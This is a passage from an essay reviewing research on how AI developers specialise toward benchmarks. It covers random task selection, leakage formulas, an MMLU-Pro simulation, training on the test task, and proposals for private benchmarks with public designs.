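The developer learns which abilities the evaluator cares about. It could learn this without seeing any scores, so limiting the reported scores, as the Ladder does, wouldn't help.

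The evaluator can respond by correcting its test. Truong and colleagues suggest that it could find gaps through user complaints, incident reports and audits of its coverage. In their model, the evaluator finds one gap per round, with larger gaps more likely to turn up, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to that gap and to similar tasks. This brings the test closer to what people need. It also makes the developer's old observations go out of date, so that it never has more than about k/ρ useful ones. The share therefore levels off at

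k / (k + ρ|F|).

With k = 10, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, it stops at 20% instead of rising towards 100%.

New questions about the same abilities don't have this effect, because they don't change what the developer believes about the test. ARC-AGI's yearly versions come closer to correcting those beliefs when they test a new ability, such as exploration, but they replace the whole test at once.

### How many tasks to reveal

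To choose k, Truong and colleagues add the noise in the score to the long-run leakage:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(k + a), where a = ρ|F|.

The total is smallest where a small increase in k reduces the noise by as much as it increases the leakage, which means

σ²/k² = a/(a + k)².

Taking square roots gives σ(a + k) = k√a, and solving for k gives

k = σa / (√a − σ).

With |F| = 400 and ρ = 0.1, a is 40. If σ is 0.5, the best k is 20/5.82, or about 3.4 tasks per round.

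| Tasks revealed per round | Noise | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.506 |

Three tasks make a very poor leaderboard, because their average has a standard error of 29 points at σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1. The formula gives so few tasks because it squares the noise but not the leakage, so an error of 0.29 counts as only 0.083. Replacing the variance with the standard error raises the best k to between five and six, but the error is still about 21 points. Averaging a model's scores over ten rounds of three tasks would reduce the error to about 9 points without revealing any extra tasks.

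Faster correction lets the evaluator reveal more. The best k is 4.7 at ρ = 0.2 but 1.3 at ρ = 0.01. However, a weekly leaderboard with ρ = 0.1 would have to move a tenth of its weight to newly discovered gaps every week. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford University's public suite of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### The MMLU-Pro experiment

Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted a statistical model to 48 models' results on its 13,542 questions, explaining the right and wrong answers by a few underlying skills. They kept eight skills, because further ones explained no more than they would in randomly shuffled data. They set up a pool of 400 tasks, each with a profile of the skills it requires.

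The simulated evaluator knew about four of the eight skills, which left it with 90 tasks that required no other skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight. Truong and colleagues varied how many skills the developer knew about, how many tasks it could practise on and how many the evaluator revealed.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer specialised in the four known skills, however many tasks there were. Under the random draw, a developer that knew about nearly all the skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible model. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. Revealing many tasks and correcting slowly was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this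 by default.

The formula for k did less well. Truong and colleagues compared it with the simulation at σ = √2, which is almost three times the maximum for scores between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.01 the formula gave 9.7 tasks per round, but 3 worked best. At ρ = 0.1 it gave 11.5, but 34 worked best, although the total loss hardly changed over a wide range of k. The formula correctly predicts that faster correction allows more openness, but I wouldn't use it to choose k.

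The experiment's only real data are the 48 models' answers, which determined the skill profiles. No company changed its training in response to a random draw, so the experiment shows that the theory works under its own assumptions, but not whether developers behave that way.

### Specialisation without cheating

Truong and colleagues' most important assumption is that developers are "always improving on measured tasks". The developer in their game can neglect an ability, but it can't memorise answers, exploit the scoring software or submit 27 variants and publish the best. The theorems therefore cover narrow specialisation but not cheating. Like Lazear's students, the developer really learns whatever it prepares for, so the evaluator can safely reuse a task it has revealed.

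Random selection also limits what a developer can gain by cheating, but no more than using all the hidden tasks every time would. A developer that has obtained a tenth of the hidden tasks will recognize, on average, a tenth of the tasks in each draw, which is the same share it would recognize in the full set.

The developer in the game also has no rivals and cares only about its average score, whereas real developers want to come first. Suppose the evaluator draws one of two skills. One company's model scores 60 on both coding and writing, a second scores 80 on coding and 20 on writing, and a third does the reverse. The first model has the best average, but it comes second whichever skill the evaluator draws. A developer that cares only about winning would do better to specialise in one skill and hope the evaluator draws it. If the evaluator tested both skills in every round, the first model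 would win, so a small k has a drawback that the formula leaves out.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models firms competing on leaderboards based on users' preferences, and finds that a shared benchmark can steer all of them towards the same capabilities. The firms would then probably neglect the same things too.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also specialise in the test's format, and drawing tasks at random doesn't hide the format if every task uses the same one. To measure how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. They chose the date because developers' reports had begun to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer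 material to the early training data.

The newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap fell to about half a point on each test.

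The researchers also recreated the newer models' advantage by giving the extra training to only some of the older models. Those models scored 9 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Training both groups on the same material removed the lead.

Contamination could also have produced the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and the ARC Challenge (a set of school-level questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). The newer models had almost no advantage in the usual format, where a program checks which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. They led by 11 to 12 points when the model instead saw all four options and had to choose one, as on MMLU. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats. The researchers also removed the list of options from MMLU, and the newer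 models' lead almost disappeared, which again suggests that the format mattered.

MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so a gain that comes from practice at multiple choice counts as gaming, whether or not the developer intended it. GSM8K is less clear, because a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics. But the experiment shows that an older model can get the same improvement with fairly little extra training.

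Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as misconduct, and they doubt that anyone can effectively detect or forbid it. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained that way were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do it. The equivalent for AI is to give every model the same preparation before the test.

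Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this remedy into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and found that the benchmarks' rankings of the models then agreed much more closely. The method needs suitable training data, which a private benchmark may not have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets similar results with one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the test questions. For a hidden test, the evaluator would have to run this training on its own machines to keep the questions from the developer.

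Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them would want to change its choice. Roughly, one developer trains for the test to overtake a rival, the rival responds, and they never reach a point where both are content to stop. If the evaluator prepares every model before testing it, a developer gains little from private practice, because its rivals will get the same practice anyway. Under mild conditions, the game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

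The remedy requires the evaluator to train the models, which is easy with downloadable ones but needs the developer's cooperation with closed ones. It would also probably not remove contamination, since a model that has memorised an answer can still reproduce it after the extra training. A company choosing a chatbot wants to know how well the product works today, not how well it might work after more training, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for that purpose.

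### When a hidden test rewards the wrong abilities

Truong and Wang also worked on the market simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. For each of 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues compared scores with satisfaction among the users whose needs best matched that benchmark. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

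In the simulation, a private benchmark weights abilities somewhat differently from its public version. The clinical benchmark mostly tests knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. But the benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the simulated developers improve at reasoning. The private version of the clinical benchmark shifts some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning.

As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 80 on reasoning and 60 on knowledge. With weights of 35% and 65%, its clinical score is 67. With equal weights, it is 70. The model is no more useful to doctors than before, so the score now overstates its value to them by 3 points more. On most of the other benchmarks, the hidden weights made the developers' strengths count for less, which lowered scores and brought them closer to users' experience.

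The gap widened on the same three benchmarks in all ten simulation runs in which language models made the developers' decisions, and in at least 96% of the 50 runs that used fixed rules. When Dave and colleagues temporarily hid the results but kept the public weights, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what would be expected by chance.

But the count of ten against three is weak evidence about real benchmarks. Dave and colleagues wrote the hidden weights by hand, and those weights largely determine which gaps widen. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the benchmarks available at the start, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. When they measured satisfaction only among users who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. They list 12 assumptions behind the result but fitted only one to data, the three-month delay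 before private scores appear.

The simulation also provides very little evidence about whether secrecy discourages gaming. In the rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from applying different weights to the same models. Changes in what the developers built had no detectable effect on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Since the weights caused most of the change and both kinds of run used the same scoring formula, the agreement between them is less impressive. I would trust the simulation to show that hidden weights can mislead users, but not to predict how often they will.

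### Private questions, public design

Hidden weights are hard to criticise because outsiders can't see them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose a compromise in which the evaluator publishes a benchmark's design but keeps its content private and changes it regularly. The design is the definition of the ability being tested, along with evidence that the score measures it. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula for combining marks into a score.

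The paper's model is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the test is useful without seeing the next exam. Truong and colleagues point out that the comparison is limited because an AI developer can record every question, while a student can't remember a whole exam and pass it on.

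They also examine four AI benchmarks. The US government's face recognition test keeps its images secret, often even after the test ends, and publishes detailed reports on errors, including differences between demographic groups. Its credibility also depends on having a neutral organiser with no product to sell. Scale AI explains its general methods but hides its datasets. Chatbot Arena has an open rating method but doesn't treat all developers equally. HELM publishes nearly everything, so developers can train on it, although its medical version withholds some items to protect patients.

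I think the proposal hides too much by keeping the scoring formula private. Truong and colleagues justify this by pointing to Chatbot Arena, arguing that developers can optimise for a known formula. But the Arena's main problems came from voters' tastes and from developers choosing which results to publish, and a secret formula would have fixed neither. In the market simulation, some private scores became more misleading because the weights changed. An evaluator could publish the weights and still hide every question.

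A public design can also undermine the random draw. If it lists only four of eight abilities, the developer learns that it can ignore the other four. The evaluator could avoid this by publishing a broad list of abilities and drawing from it in each round, without saying which ones will come up. It would have to test every ability on the list at least occasionally, or developers would eventually notice which ones never appear.

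The paper also reviews economic research on secrecy, some of which is unfavourable. One study found that a hidden rule can make an evaluator's decisions less accurate, particularly when the evaluator doesn't know what people think the rule is. Another found that people who share information can work out a hidden rule together, which puts those outside the group at a disadvantage. Large developers that exchange staff or buy data from the same suppliers might have a similar advantage over small ones.

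The case studies show that parts of the proposal are practical, but the paper doesn't test whether the proposal reduces gaming or makes outsiders trust a score more. None of the benchmarks the paper examines fully meets its standard. The most useful evidence would show whether models with higher hidden-test scores also do better in the work people later give them, much like the evidence the College Board collects for its own tests.
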